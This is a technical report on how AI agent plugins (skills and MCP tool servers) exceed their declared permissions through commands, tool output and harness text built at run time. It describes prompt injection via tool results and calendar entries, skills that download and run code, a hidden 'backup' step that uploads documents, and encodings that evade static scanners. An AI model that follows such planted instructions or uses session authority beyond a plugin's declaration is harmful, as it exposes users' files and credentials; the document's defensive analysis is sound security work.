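# How AI agent plugins exceed their declared permissions through content built at run time

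## Plugins, declared permissions and the authority of the agent session

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. A user sets a goal, and the model picks a tool, such as a web search or a command on the user's computer, reads the result and picks again. Plugins from third parties extend what an agent can do by supplying instructions, code or connections to outside services. Most plugin formats have some kind of manifest, which is structured text that names the plugin, describes its purpose and may list the resources and access levels it needs. That list is the plugin's declared scope. Its effective privileges are the resources and access levels it uses in a run, whether directly or through the agent.

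What a plugin does can differ from what it declares. Some of the commands, code and instructions that determine its behavior appear only while it runs. A script may assemble a command from fragments or download further code, and the model may write a new program because the plugin's instructions call for one. Inspecting the plugin's files before installation cannot reveal this later material. How much this matters depends on what stops a plugin from doing things it never declared. In skills and tool servers, the two formats that agents now commonly use, the declaration itself blocks almost nothing.

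### Agents, harnesses and two kinds of plugin

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent based on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The harness is the software that runs this loop. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness first builds a prompt from the request, the session history, stored notes such as the user's location, and short descriptions of the available tools and skills. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses that text, runs the weather tool and appends the forecast to the messages. The model then calls the spreadsheet tool, and the loop continues until the model signals that the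 task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

The model never accesses files or the network directly. Each tool call passes through the harness, where a user can approve or refuse it. The AI company Anthropic says that in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier decides most permission prompts instead of the user. A program that a tool call has started is harder to oversee, because it deals with the operating system directly and can take its next step without going through the harness.

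A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, have since adopted it (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

Skills load in stages to save room in the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the harness starts by loading only the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. When the model matches a description to the user's request, the full SKILL.md file enters the context; its recommended length is under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference files come last, and only if the task needs them. Even then, as Li and colleagues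 point out, a script's source code stays outside the context. The agent runs the script and gets back its output, so the model acts on the result without the code that produced it in its context.

A skill's instructions describe how to reach a goal rather than prescribe a fixed sequence of steps, and the model chooses the tool calls at run time. Pirch and colleagues stress that the same skill can lead to different calls when the model, task or surrounding context changes.

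A tool server, by contrast, is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol introduced in November 2024. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The model fills in the arguments, and the server's code does the work on the user's own machine or a remote one. Anthropic explains that an MCP server adds new tools to the agent, whereas a skill runs through a tool that Claude Code already has. A harness can therefore identify which server a call goes to, but the actions a skill causes look much like the agent's own file edits and shell commands (a shell is the program that executes typed commands).

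The schema limits the requests the model can send to a server, but not what the server's code does with them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project warned in its November 2025 specification that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guidance page for plugin developers, notes that server-side code has no network restrictions beyond those of its hosting environment.

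### What an author can declare

Besides the schema, the developer of an MCP server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed domain. By default, a harness should assume that a tool without hints writes, may make destructive changes and reaches the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warned on its blog in March 2026 that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so harnesses must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The project recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee. Even accurate hints give only a rough indication of risk, because they cannot name a folder, an account or an internet address.

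In its July 2026 specification, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends that there always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. This recommendation is for the makers of harnesses and puts no obligation on the server.

Skills can declare even less. A skill's manifest is its frontmatter, a short header at the top of SKILL.md, for which the standard defines six fields. The name and description are required. The optional fields are a licence, free-form metadata, a compatibility note of up to 500 characters, and "allowed-tools". Only the compatibility note and "allowed-tools" come close to stating what the skill needs. The compatibility note is prose, and an author may use it to say that the skill requires a certain program or internet access. The reference validator that Agent Skills recommends checks the form of the header and the naming rules, but does not compare the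 header with the scripts in the folder. When the specification came out as an open standard, Willison (2025) read it and called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

The "allowed-tools" field lists tools that are "pre-approved to run"; despite its name, it does not restrict a skill to those tools. The standard marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary between agents. In Claude Code, a skill that lists the version-control program git lets the model run git commands without asking the user, from the moment the skill starts until the user sends the next message. Every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary permission settings. The field takes effect even in a non-interactive run inside a folder that the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises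 users to review the field before they run Claude Code on someone else's repository.

By contrast, two newer controls in Claude Code restrict what a skill can do. An author can list tools under "disallowed-tools" to make them unavailable to the model until the user's next message. This field is Anthropic's extension to the six standard ones, and a hostile author will leave it empty. The stronger control is an administrator setting that makes Claude Code ignore "allowed-tools" in personal and project skills, so the listed tools go through the organisation's rules and the normal permission prompt.

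Other harnesses treat the same line differently. Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* states that "allowed-tools" has no effect in the Agent SDK, the company's kit for developers who build their own agents, and that the developer's own configuration decides which tools the agent may use. Documentation can also be misleading. An undated Anthropic page in Traditional Chinese says the field restricts a skill to the listed tools, the reverse of what the current English page states. A reviewer has to check the harness and version that will load a manifest to know what a line in it does.

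### Ambient authority

If the manifest does not limit what a skill can do, the limits are those of the agent session. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installation as copying a folder to where the agent looks for it, after which the skill operates with the shell, files, network access and credentials that the agent already has. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for privilege that code has because of the session it runs in, and that nobody granted to it specifically. Installation adds no privileges to the session, but it lets the skill's author direct an agent that already has many.

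Li and colleagues define *A* as the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* as the subset that a skill declares in its description and optional fields. The user who installs the skill reviews and approves *D*, but the skill is granted *A*, for later sessions as well. Every installed skill can therefore also take the actions in *A* ∖ *D*, which it did not declare. The size of *A* depends on the deployment. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation modes that Claude Code now offers.

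On Android, by contrast, an app's developer declares permissions in advance, the user has to grant them, and the system blocks anything the app did not request. Browser extensions work the same way. This enforcement makes it safer for developers to request too many permissions than too few. Pandey and colleagues note that earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants all found over-requesting.

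ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to April 2024, had a binding manifest. The plugins ran on the provider's servers, and the model could call only the operations that the manifest defined. OpenAI also reviewed each plugin before publication. Few developers and users adopted the format. Li and colleagues attribute this to the programming skill needed to write a manifest, the restriction to remote calls, and the lack of any way to express a multi-step procedure. Skills removed all three obstacles. Anyone who can write instructions can write a skill, and it can tell the agent to do anything the agent is able to do. This breadth is much of a skill's appeal, but it is also why the declaration does little to limit what the skill can do.

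Ambient authority violates the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have access only to what its task requires. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a weather skill, which has no reason to read private email. OpenAI urges plugin developers to request only the scopes, storage and network permissions they need, but following this advice depends on the developer's goodwill. To enforce the principle, a harness or an operating system has to check actions while the plugin runs.

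Excess privilege is dangerous even in a program that isn't malicious. Someone who lacks a privilege may be able to get a program that has it to use it for a purpose other than the intended one. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in a 1988 article. In the standard example, a compiler has the right to write to a system's billing file. A user who lacks that right names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. An agent is in the compiler's position whenever it follows a skill's instructions to use the session's authority against the user. The skill needs no privilege of its own because the agent already has it.

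The instructions need not come from the plugin's author either. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads as part of its task, and the model follows them. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. The Model Context Protocol project cites a demonstration that combines a calendar event with a malicious description, an MCP server that reads the calendar, and a tool that executes code on the user's machine. The calendar server does only what it declares, but it delivers the attacker's text to a model that can also act on it. The risk therefore comes from the session as a whole, where users routinely combine tools from several servers. Instructions and data are even harder to separate in skills, since a skill consists of instructions to begin with. Li and colleagues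 compare skills with database queries, where a programmer can send the query and the user's data through separate channels so that the data can never turn into a command, whereas SKILL.md has only one channel.

### How much authors declare in practice

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skill listings between 28 July and 25 August 2026, including 3,947 from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They could parse the frontmatter of 6,061, of which 770 declared at least one tool under "allowed-tools".

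To check whether the declarations were accurate, the researchers had a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 for most listings) read every file in a skill's folder and infer what the skill could do. By this measure, half of all listings could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could reach credentials. The researchers then compared the model's labels with the "allowed-tools" field on five classes of capability that both can express. They left out credentials and environment variables (settings that a session passes to its programs, often including passwords) because the field has no term for them.

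| Marketplace | Listings with readable frontmatter | Listings that declare tools | Share of declaring listings that understate |
|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp | 3,865 | 382 (9.9%) | 31% |
| ClawHub | 2,196 | 388 (17.7%) | 88% |
| Both | 6,061 | 770 (12.7%) | 59% |

Authors on ClawHub declare permissions almost twice as often as those on skillsmp, but their declarations are far less accurate. Across both marketplaces, 457 declarations understated what the skill could do and 304 overstated it; 157 did both, for different classes of capability, and only 166 matched. Authors mostly omit shell commands and network access, and they tend to list file reading when the skill doesn't need it.

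"Understate" is too harsh a word for this field, because an author who leaves the shell off a list of pre-approved tools may want the user to confirm each command, which is the cautious choice. A reviewer may mistake the short list for a full inventory, but the user still gets a prompt for any tool left off it. An overstated list does more direct harm because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

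The figures also differ in reliability. The finding that about one listing in eight declares anything comes from counting a field, while the 59% depends on a model's reading of the files, which the researchers had no external ground truth to check. The paper discloses that three of its five authors work for Metano Labs, which builds and operates the scanner. The sample leaves out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and a single publisher accounts for 266 listings. Sandbox runs offer some support. When an agent ran the declaring listings, 91 used at least one of the comparable capabilities, and 54 of those used a class they had not declared. But most listings ran only once, with no control run to separate the skill's effects from the agent's usual behavior. The 59% counts skills that could go beyond their declared lists, and showing that one did so in a given run requires a test that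 ties a particular action to the plugin.

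## Defining when a plugin exceeds its declared scope

A plugin exceeds its declared scope when one of its actions needs a privilege that its manifest does not list. To show this, a reviewer needs a record of the run, a rule for matching each action to the privilege it needs, and a manifest to compare them with. Several papers from 2026 formalise this comparison in much the same way, but they differ on which actions count and give less detail on how to decide whether an action was the plugin's.

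### The containment test

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, writes *P* for the permissions a plugin declares and *B* for the set of operations it carries out at run time. A function π gives the permissions that each operation *o* requires. The plugin is within its scope if

⋃ π(*o*) ⊆ *P*, taken over every *o* in *B*.

A plugin stays within its declared scope if every permission needed for what it did is in the declared set, and exceeds that scope if even one is not. Because *B* contains operations rather than lines of code, the test treats a command the same way whether it was in the plugin's files or was built just before it ran.

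Ge defines a malicious plugin as one that fails the comparison, still performs its legitimate function, and is one the host agent cannot tell from a benign plugin. A plugin can exceed its scope without meeting the last two conditions. For example, a plugin fails the comparison if it uses network access that its author forgot to list. Ge also points out that *P* is self-reported, so the party being tested supplies one side of the comparison.

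Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, calls the property capability containment and specifies the record in more detail. The record, or trace, lists in order every tool call the model requests and every effect the skill's scripts have on the system. Each entry includes the capability involved (such as reading a file or sending data over the network), whether it came from the model or a script, and whether the harness or the user allowed or refused it. A session satisfies containment if every capability in the trace is in the declared set. A skill may declare more capabilities than it uses.

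"Anywhere" in Metere's definition includes calls that the harness denied or the user rejected. Ge's definition covers only operations that a plugin performs. If the harness blocks a plugin's undeclared upload, the plugin is still within scope under Ge's definition, but the session fails under Metere's. A marketplace deciding whether to list a plugin should count blocked attempts, because they are good evidence about the plugin. Someone working out what data left a machine needs only the completed actions. Metere's proof that three verification methods jointly guarantee containment shows that no undeclared call reaches the system. The model may still generate such a call, and the refused call stays in the trace, so the proof supports a narrower property than the definition states.

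Approval does not turn a failure into a pass either, because the comparison ignores what the harness or the user decided. An upload that the user confirmed in a prompt is authorised but still undeclared.

Metere's trace also records the arguments of each action, such as the file path or host, but the containment test compares only the names of capabilities. A skill that declares network access to reach its own service therefore passes even when it sends data somewhere else. Metere acknowledges that a session also passes if the model puts sensitive information into an ordinary reply, because this uses no capability.

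### Eight resources and four levels

To apply the test, a reviewer needs units in which to state both the declaration and the requirement. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, provides a set of them for SkillFortify, a tool that inspects skill files before installation. There are eight resource types: filesystem, network, environment, shell, invocation of other skills, clipboard, browser and database. Access to each has one of four levels, in ascending order:

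- NONE: no access.
- READ: the skill may observe the resource but not change it.
- WRITE: the skill may observe and change it.
- ADMIN: the skill may also grant or revoke access for others.

A capability is a pair of a resource and a level, such as (filesystem, READ). A declaration assigns one level to each of the eight resources, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 declarations. One declaration covers another if its level is at least as high on every resource. This ordering is a lattice, so any two declarations have a smallest declaration that covers both, found by taking the higher level on each resource. A run's effective privileges are computed the same way, by taking the highest level that any action needed on each resource, so they can be compared directly with the declaration.

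Bhardwaj defines the required capability of an action as the minimum capability it needs. Reading a file requires (filesystem, READ), and executing a shell command requires (shell, WRITE). In SkillFortify's rules for reading files, a web address implies at least network READ, and an HTTP method that submits data, such as POST, implies network WRITE. A violation occurs on every resource where the required level exceeds the declared level.

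A hypothetical report plugin reads project records, fetches a template from the web and produces a summary. It declares filesystem READ, network READ and shell WRITE, which leaves everything else at NONE. It builds its only shell command at run time, so the finished command doesn't appear in its files. The command saves the summary as a new file and uploads it to a server with a POST request.

| Action | Required | Declared | Result |
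|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project records | filesystem READ | filesystem READ | within scope |
| Fetch the template | network READ | network READ | within scope |
| Start the assembled command | shell WRITE | shell WRITE | within scope |
| Save the summary as a file | filesystem WRITE | filesystem READ | violation |
| Upload the file | network WRITE | network READ | violation |

The run's effective privileges are WRITE on all three resources, but the declaration covers only one of them. Bhardwaj's violation set therefore contains the other two. Because it lists resources rather than actions, it would be the same if the plugin had saved and uploaded a hundred files. The set is enough to show that the plugin exceeded its declared scope, but an investigator would also want to see the individual actions.

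The four permission levels miss some distinctions. WRITE includes READ, so a plugin author cannot request permission to add to a log without also requesting permission to read it. A plugin with only network READ can still send data off the machine, because requesting a web page sends an address to the server, and the address can contain data.

### What a declared shell permits

The report plugin's author could reply that the plugin declared shell WRITE, that people use shells to write and upload files, and that anyone who approved a shell therefore approved both actions. Pandey and colleagues support the factual part of this argument. They call the shell a general capability through which the others are largely reachable, and conclude that even an accurate declaration cannot establish the limits of what a skill does through a shell.

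If the reply is right, declaring a shell amounts to declaring the highest level that the session's shell can reach on every resource. The report plugin would then have committed no violation, and no plugin that declares a shell could commit one without breaking out of the session. The report plugin's entries for filesystem READ and network READ would give the user no information. Shell access is so common among skills that, if they all declared it honestly, the test would not cover a large part of the market.

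On the other reading, shell WRITE permits the plugin to start a command, but each effect of that command needs its own entry. Bhardwaj's definitions imply this reading, because one capability covers another only when both apply to the same resource. This reading also gives meaning to the author's choice of READ for the filesystem and the network. A user who sees those entries can reasonably expect the plugin not to change files or submit data, and the two violations in the table break that expectation.

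The itemised reading is better, but it requires a record of what each command did to files and network connections. The harness logs the last three rows of the table as a single shell call that needs one declared capability, so the other two rows are missing from its log and no violation appears. A reviewer who adopts the itemised definition but keeps only the harness's log is in practice applying the author's reading.

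*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns the itemised reading into a procedure. SkillGuard is a permission system that checks a skill's actions as it runs. When its policy allows a shell command, a separate model works out which lower-level capabilities the command and any scripts it refers to will need, and the system checks those against the policy too. In the paper's example, someone has added a plausible "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, and the script behind that step posts the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocks the script because the skill's manifest does not declare posting to the web. Metere's rule for analysis before the run is stricter. It treats a script that starts a program the analyser has not examined as capable of every effect. That is the safe assumption when nobody can see inside the command, but under it the report plugin would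 fail even if its command only printed the date.

Any coarse entry hides differences among the actions it covers, and the shell is an extreme case. Under filesystem READ, the test gives the same result whether the report plugin reads the project records or the user's private keys. Pan and colleagues narrow the entries with a vocabulary that separates actions the four levels merge, such as writing a file and deleting it. A skill's author can also attach constraints that limit an entry to the workspace or to certain paths. To check whether the vocabulary was complete, two of the researchers read 1,260 skills and marked each resource that the instructions told the agent to act on. They found 1,408 such mentions in 784 skills, and all but one fitted a term they had already defined. Naming the type of resource therefore seems manageable, but specifying which files and servers is harder. The paper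 calls for lists of permitted targets for some high-risk permissions in its error analysis.

The problem is starker when a skill has no declaration. If a missing entry means NONE, almost any useful skill without a declaration violates its scope with its first action, whereas if it means no limit, the skill can never violate its scope. Bhardwaj makes the comparison only for skills that declare a capability set. Most skills list no tools, so the verdict on them would depend on the default the tester chooses or on a declaration someone else writes for them.

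### The declaration, the session and the task

The author's declaration is one possible standard. A reviewer could also ask whether the plugin exceeded the privileges of its session or did more than the user's current task called for.

In an ordinary deployment, the session is the most permissive of these baselines. If the user's account can write and upload files, the report plugin stays within the session's privileges when it does so. The operating system or sandbox blocks any action that exceeds those privileges, unless the plugin exploits a flaw in one of them.

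Using the task as the baseline, *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines over-privilege for each action under each request. The definition covers privilege-relevant actions, such as accessing sensitive data, sending data externally, executing commands and making lasting changes to the system. Such an action is over-privileged if the user's prompt does not authorise it or the task does not need it. The test for authorisation compares the operation, data source, destination and side effects with what the prompt conveys. The test for necessity removes or disables the action and leaves the rest of the skill unchanged. If the run still follows the core steps, produces the side effects the user asked for and meets the user's goal, the action was unnecessary, even if the output differs from the original.

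The paper illustrates this with a skill that analyses code repositories. If a user asks it to include the host environment in its analysis and synchronise the report with a server, collecting local context and sending the report are part of the job. The same two actions are over-privileged when a user asks only for a local summary of risky recent changes. The skill is identical in both cases, so a verdict that ignores the user's request would be wrong for one of them.

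Applied to the report plugin, the three baselines separate as follows.

| Request and action | Against the declaration | Against the session | Against the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the summary to be saved and uploaded; plugin does both | violation | within | within |
| User asks to see the summary on screen; plugin also saves and uploads it | violation | within | over-privileged |
| User asks to see the summary on screen; plugin also reads private keys | within | within | over-privileged |
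| User asks for the summary in a folder that the sandbox has made read-only; plugin tries to write there | violation | exceeds | within |

No column in the table can replace another. The private keys example shows the advantage of the task baseline, which catches misuse of a privilege that the author declared openly. But the baseline has to be worked out for every request, and somebody has to interpret what a sentence in ordinary language authorises. The necessity test also examines only one action at a time. If a plugin delivers a report to the right recipient by two routes, the test counts both deliveries as unnecessary, because removing either one leaves the task complete, even though removing both would not. For delivery tasks, *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the host fixes a contract before the run that specifies a recipient, a check that the delivered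 object must pass and a limit on the total amount. Such a contract leaves little to interpretation, but someone has to write it for each task.

A declaration is cruder than the other two baselines, but it exists before the run and stays the same from one request to the next, and a program can compare it with a trace. This section therefore defines a scope violation by the declaration and treats departures from the other baselines as separate findings. SkillGuard's session record likewise lists the declared pool, the task scope and the permissions granted so far separately.

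### In what sense the plugin escalates

The session baseline gives reason to doubt that these cases are privilege escalation, as they are commonly described. In operating-system security, escalation usually means that a program obtains a right its account did not have. Pandey and colleagues stress that installing a skill adds no such right, so by that standard the report plugin has not escalated its privileges.

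The term "privilege escalation" fits if one counts the plugin's privileges rather than the session's. Bhardwaj defines it as acquiring access rights beyond the skill's declared set. Pan and colleagues argue for the view behind this definition, that a skill should be a security principal, meaning that the system grants or refuses permissions to the skill itself.

A plugin can gain a privilege through the agent even when the agent's session gains none. This is a confused deputy problem, with the plugin as the requester and the agent as the deputy. The formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) requires that the deputy use its privilege as a consequence of a request from a party that lacks it. For example, a report plugin's declaration does not include network WRITE, but the agent's session has it. The plugin supplies a command, and the agent's shell performs the upload.

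In the usual application to agents, the user lacks permission and gains access through the agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent that has access to list everyone's salary. With a plugin, the user normally has permission and the third party lacks it, so checking the user's permissions cannot detect the problem.

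The claim that the plugin lacks a privilege deserves some scepticism, because it assumes there is a record of which privileges the plugin holds. Bhardwaj's guarantee for run-time checks assumes an environment without ambient authority, in which a skill holds exactly the capabilities it was given. Most current harnesses keep no such record, so the declared scope has to be used instead. "Escalation" then means that the plugin went beyond what its author told the user, not that it bypassed an access control.

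### Whose action is it?

The definitions all refer to the plugin's actions, but other components carry out much of what a plugin causes. If the report plugin in the example contained no upload command, its instructions could still tell the model to publish the summary, and the model could call an upload tool from another plugin, a server that declares network WRITE. The server would stay within its declared scope and the report plugin would make no network connection, but the report plugin's text would still have caused the file to leave the machine.

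If an action is attributed to whichever component executed it, there is no violation here. Ordinary logs make it easy to reach this conclusion. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent delegates a task to another, which invokes a third-party skill that calls an outside service. The log records the service call, but not who initiated the task or that the agent selected the skill during the run. The service that receives the call cannot trace its origin either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a request to summarise invoices, where text in an email calls for a payment. An orchestrating agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential. The tool can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that text in an email caused the call.

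Another answer puts responsibility on whoever accepts an instruction. Under the "downstream principle" in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agent is responsible for accepting the model's recommendations and activating its tools. This has some merit as a liability rule, since the maker of the harness can refuse the call. But it fails as a rule for detecting scope violations, because it would clear every plugin that works through instructions, since such a plugin only proposes actions that the agent then accepts.

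A more useful rule attributes an action to its origin. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) calls this origin the substantive source, meaning the component that established the instruction, information or condition that explains the action. A component that merely relays, retrieves or executes content from elsewhere is not the source. The rule therefore attributes the upload to the report plugin, not to the server that executed it. It also clears a benign calendar server that passes on an attacker's text.

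This rule is harder to apply to content fetched at run time. If the report plugin downloads its publishing instructions from a web page, a literal reading treats the page as the source, which would let an author escape attribution by keeping the instructions elsewhere. Unlike the calendar server, which returns data that the user asked for, the report plugin directs the agent to obtain instructions and follow them. A sensible definition therefore treats content as the plugin's own if the plugin is written to load it as code or instructions, wherever it is stored.

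*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, similarly separates control from evidence. It tests whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if the material the agent has read could supply facts and parameters but not steer the agent. The upload passes if the user asked for the summary to be published, even if the plugin supplied the server's address, but fails if the user asked only to see it, because the upload then depends on the plugin's steering. The test needs some adjustment for skills, because a user who invokes a skill wants it to steer the agent to some extent. The declaration can set that extent. The plugin may steer the agent towards actions within its declared scope, and any action outside that scope that depends on its steering is a violation attributable to the plugin.

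Bhardwaj's rule for delegation gives the same result when one skill calls another. The called skill may use only capabilities that its caller also has. A report plugin with network READ therefore cannot get a file uploaded by passing it to a skill with network WRITE. Without such a rule, a plugin could declare few capabilities and gain others by calling skills that have them.

Applying any of these rules requires evidence of what caused an action, and the obvious sources are weak. The origin labels in Metere's trace separate the model's tool calls from the effects of the skill's scripts, but the user, the plugin or a web page may have prompted a call that the model made. A program that the model writes on the plugin's instructions is harder still to attribute, since it is not one of the skill's own scripts. Asking the agent is not a reliable substitute, because *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*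 (2026) found that the skill an agent credits can differ from the one that changed its decision, and that the source of an influence is lost when it passes between agents. The experiments covered fixed, text-only skills in two domains.

A more direct test is to give the agent the same task with and without the plugin and see whether the action disappears when the plugin is removed. Wu and colleagues instead removed a single action, which shows whether the task needed the action but not what caused it. Pandey and colleagues ran controls without the plugin for a small part of their sample. Shell use and reads of environment variables occurred in the control run for every listing, so neither could be attributed to a skill. Because a model may choose differently on each attempt, an action may appear in only one of two runs by chance, so the comparison has to rest on how often the action occurs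 over repeated runs.

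## How content made at run time widens a plugin's privileges

Several components of an agent session act on text. The operating system runs commands and programs, the model follows instructions by calling tools, and the harness processes placeholders and settings before the model reads anything. Wu and colleagues describe a skill as shaping both the agent's decisions and its side effects. A reviewer who records only the side effects will see that a file was sent off the machine, but not why.

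Run-time content can widen a plugin's privileges in four ways. A script can assemble a command and run it. The plugin's output can contain instructions that the model carries out with other tools. The harness can add text and run commands while it loads the plugin. The plugin can also write to a settings or memory file that a later session treats as permission. Each route leaves evidence in a different place, so a check that catches one can miss the other three.

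### Commands and code that a script assembles

A script builds a command in memory from whatever it can read, such as the arguments of the model's call, a file from the user or a server's reply. It then passes the command to a shell or a language interpreter, which executes it. Legitimate scripts do this routinely. For example, when a script converts images, the command has to include a file name that the script's author could not have known in advance.

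The privileges a plugin gains depend on what it assembles. A command or a piece of code runs with the session's ambient authority unless a sandbox limits it, so it can reach files, the network and stored credentials in one step. A plugin that assembles an address usually keeps the same level of access, such as network READ, but it now contacts a server whose address nobody saw in its files. The containment test does not detect this change because it compares only the names of capabilities.

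Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a SKILL.md file may also direct the agent to a bundled script that downloads and runs a program from the network. They report that security researchers ran live ransomware through a skill in December 2025. After the user approved the skill once, it could write files, download code and open connections without another prompt.

Permission prompts help little because the harness handles only the start of the script. Anthropic documents a way for a skill to run its own bundled script in Claude Code without a prompt. The skill's author puts a variable for the skill's folder in both the instructions and the "allowed-tools" field, so that the permission rule matches the exact command that starts the script. The rule is suitably narrow, but it approves only the launch of one file.

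The plugin's files show how the script builds a command but not the command itself. How much an inspector can learn from the files depends on where the parts of the command come from. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 266 malicious skills, mostly by inserting attacks into real ones, and ran a static analyser on them. It flagged 24 of 29 skills with a dangerous command in plain text, 13 of 29 with an encoded command, and only 8 of 29 that ran a script from a remote server. Skills that run a remote script need little more in their files than an address and a request. More elaborate concealment did not prevent detection when skills hid their code inside other data. The analyser flagged 26 of 28 of these, because both the hidden data and the code that unpacks it look unusual. The samples are synthetic and few, so the ranking of the detection rates is more informative than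 the rates themselves.

The operating system receives the final command line when the process starts, and then every file and network operation the process requests. A monitor at that level can record details that the plugin's files don't specify.

A plugin can also exceed its declared permissions by accident. Suppose the report plugin from the previous section puts the project's name into its command, and someone has chosen a name with characters that the shell reads as the start of a second command. The shell then runs that command too, with the plugin's privileges, which is called command injection. Comparing what ran with the plugin's declaration gives the same result whether the author planned this or made a mistake that let in someone else's harmful text. To tell malice from error, an investigator needs the data that went into the command as well as the command itself.

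### Output that the model follows

A plugin can cause an undeclared action without executing anything unusual itself. When its script prints text or its server returns a result, the harness adds that output to the model's context. If the output contains instructions, the model may follow them using any suitable tool in the session, which gives the plugin the use of tools it never declared, including those of other plugins.

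In the previous section's example, the report plugin's instructions led the model to publish the summary with another plugin's upload tool. If the request to publish is in the script's output instead, a reviewer won't find it in SKILL.md. It might not be in the script's source code either, because a script can fetch the wording or produce it only under certain conditions.

Model providers try to limit this by ranking the parts of the context. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) explains that each part has a role. OpenAI distinguishes five roles, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Providers have trained their models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict. Tool results have the lowest role, so in principle a model should treat an instruction in a script's output as information about the output.

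Many honest plugins depend on the model acting on what it reads in tool results. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write skills, found that 76% of skills document the use of tools or scripts, a category that covers parameters and expected output formats. One skill for tracing code gives the agent a command to run and explains how to interpret the structured output. Half of the skills contain advice on handling failures. An error message that names the setting to change is in effect an instruction, and a model that ignored it would be a poor assistant. A filter therefore cannot treat every imperative sentence in a tool result as an attack.

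An attack may succeed even when the model doesn't follow the planted instructions. In one test by Li, Cui and colleagues, the user had told the model to report suspicious instructions rather than follow them. The model recognised the planted text and quoted it to the user. But the harness took its tool calls from marked passages in the model's ordinary replies, and it executed part of the quotation as a request to write a file. The user had allowed the agent to read and edit files but not to run commands, so the attacker could use it to write a file but not to run a command. A defence that checks only whether the model obeys an instruction would miss this attack.

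The conversation record shows the text of the plugin's result, followed by a tool call attributed to the model. Neither entry looks wrong alone, so an investigator has to link the call to the result. This can be done either by origin tracking, which labels the result and follows the label into the later call, or by running the task repeatedly without the plugin to see whether the model still makes the call. Static analysis has much less evidence to use, and none when the plugin relies on a remote server, because the code that writes the result is on someone else's machine.

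The same pair of entries appears when the plugin is not malicious. A plugin that returns web pages will eventually return one in which a third party has hidden instructions, which is a prompt injection. Li, Cui and colleagues distinguish an attacker who controls only outside content from one who publishes the plugin, and found that either could use every weakness in their study. The tool result alone is not enough to identify which attacker caused the action, so an investigator also has to examine what the plugin received.

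### Text and commands that the harness adds while loading

The text that reaches the model can differ from the text in the plugin's files. Some harnesses rewrite a skill while loading it, and every harness sets the role assigned to the skill's text.

The simplest kind of rewriting is filling in arguments. A skill for fixing software issues may contain a placeholder for the issue number, which Claude Code replaces with whatever follows the skill's name. If the skill has no placeholder, Claude Code appends the arguments at the end. Anthropic states that both the user and the model can supply arguments. A model may therefore copy an argument from a page it has just read, which puts text from that page among the skill's instructions. This is harmless if the argument is an issue number, but much riskier if it is free text.

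Claude Code can also run shell commands while it loads a skill. The skill's author marks a command in SKILL.md, and the harness runs it and replaces it with its output before the model receives the text, so the model cannot refuse the command. Anthropic describes this as "preprocessing, not something Claude executes". According to Li, Cui and colleagues, the commands run with the privileges of the agent process.

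These commands are easier to find in advance than the ones a script assembles, because they appear in SKILL.md in a fixed notation that a scanner can detect. Their output, however, may differ on every run, and when it does, Claude Code adds the full skill text to the conversation again. The output replaces the command, so a reviewer who sees only the model's input cannot tell which command produced it. Claude Code does not search the output for further commands, which prevents one load-time command from introducing another. But the model still reads the output and may follow instructions in it.

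A skill written in good faith can give a stranger's text more authority in this way. One of Anthropic's examples fetches the changes in a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) and inserts them into the skill's instructions at load time. The model then receives them as part of a skill, whereas if it had requested them with a tool, they would have arrived as a tool result, in the least trusted role.

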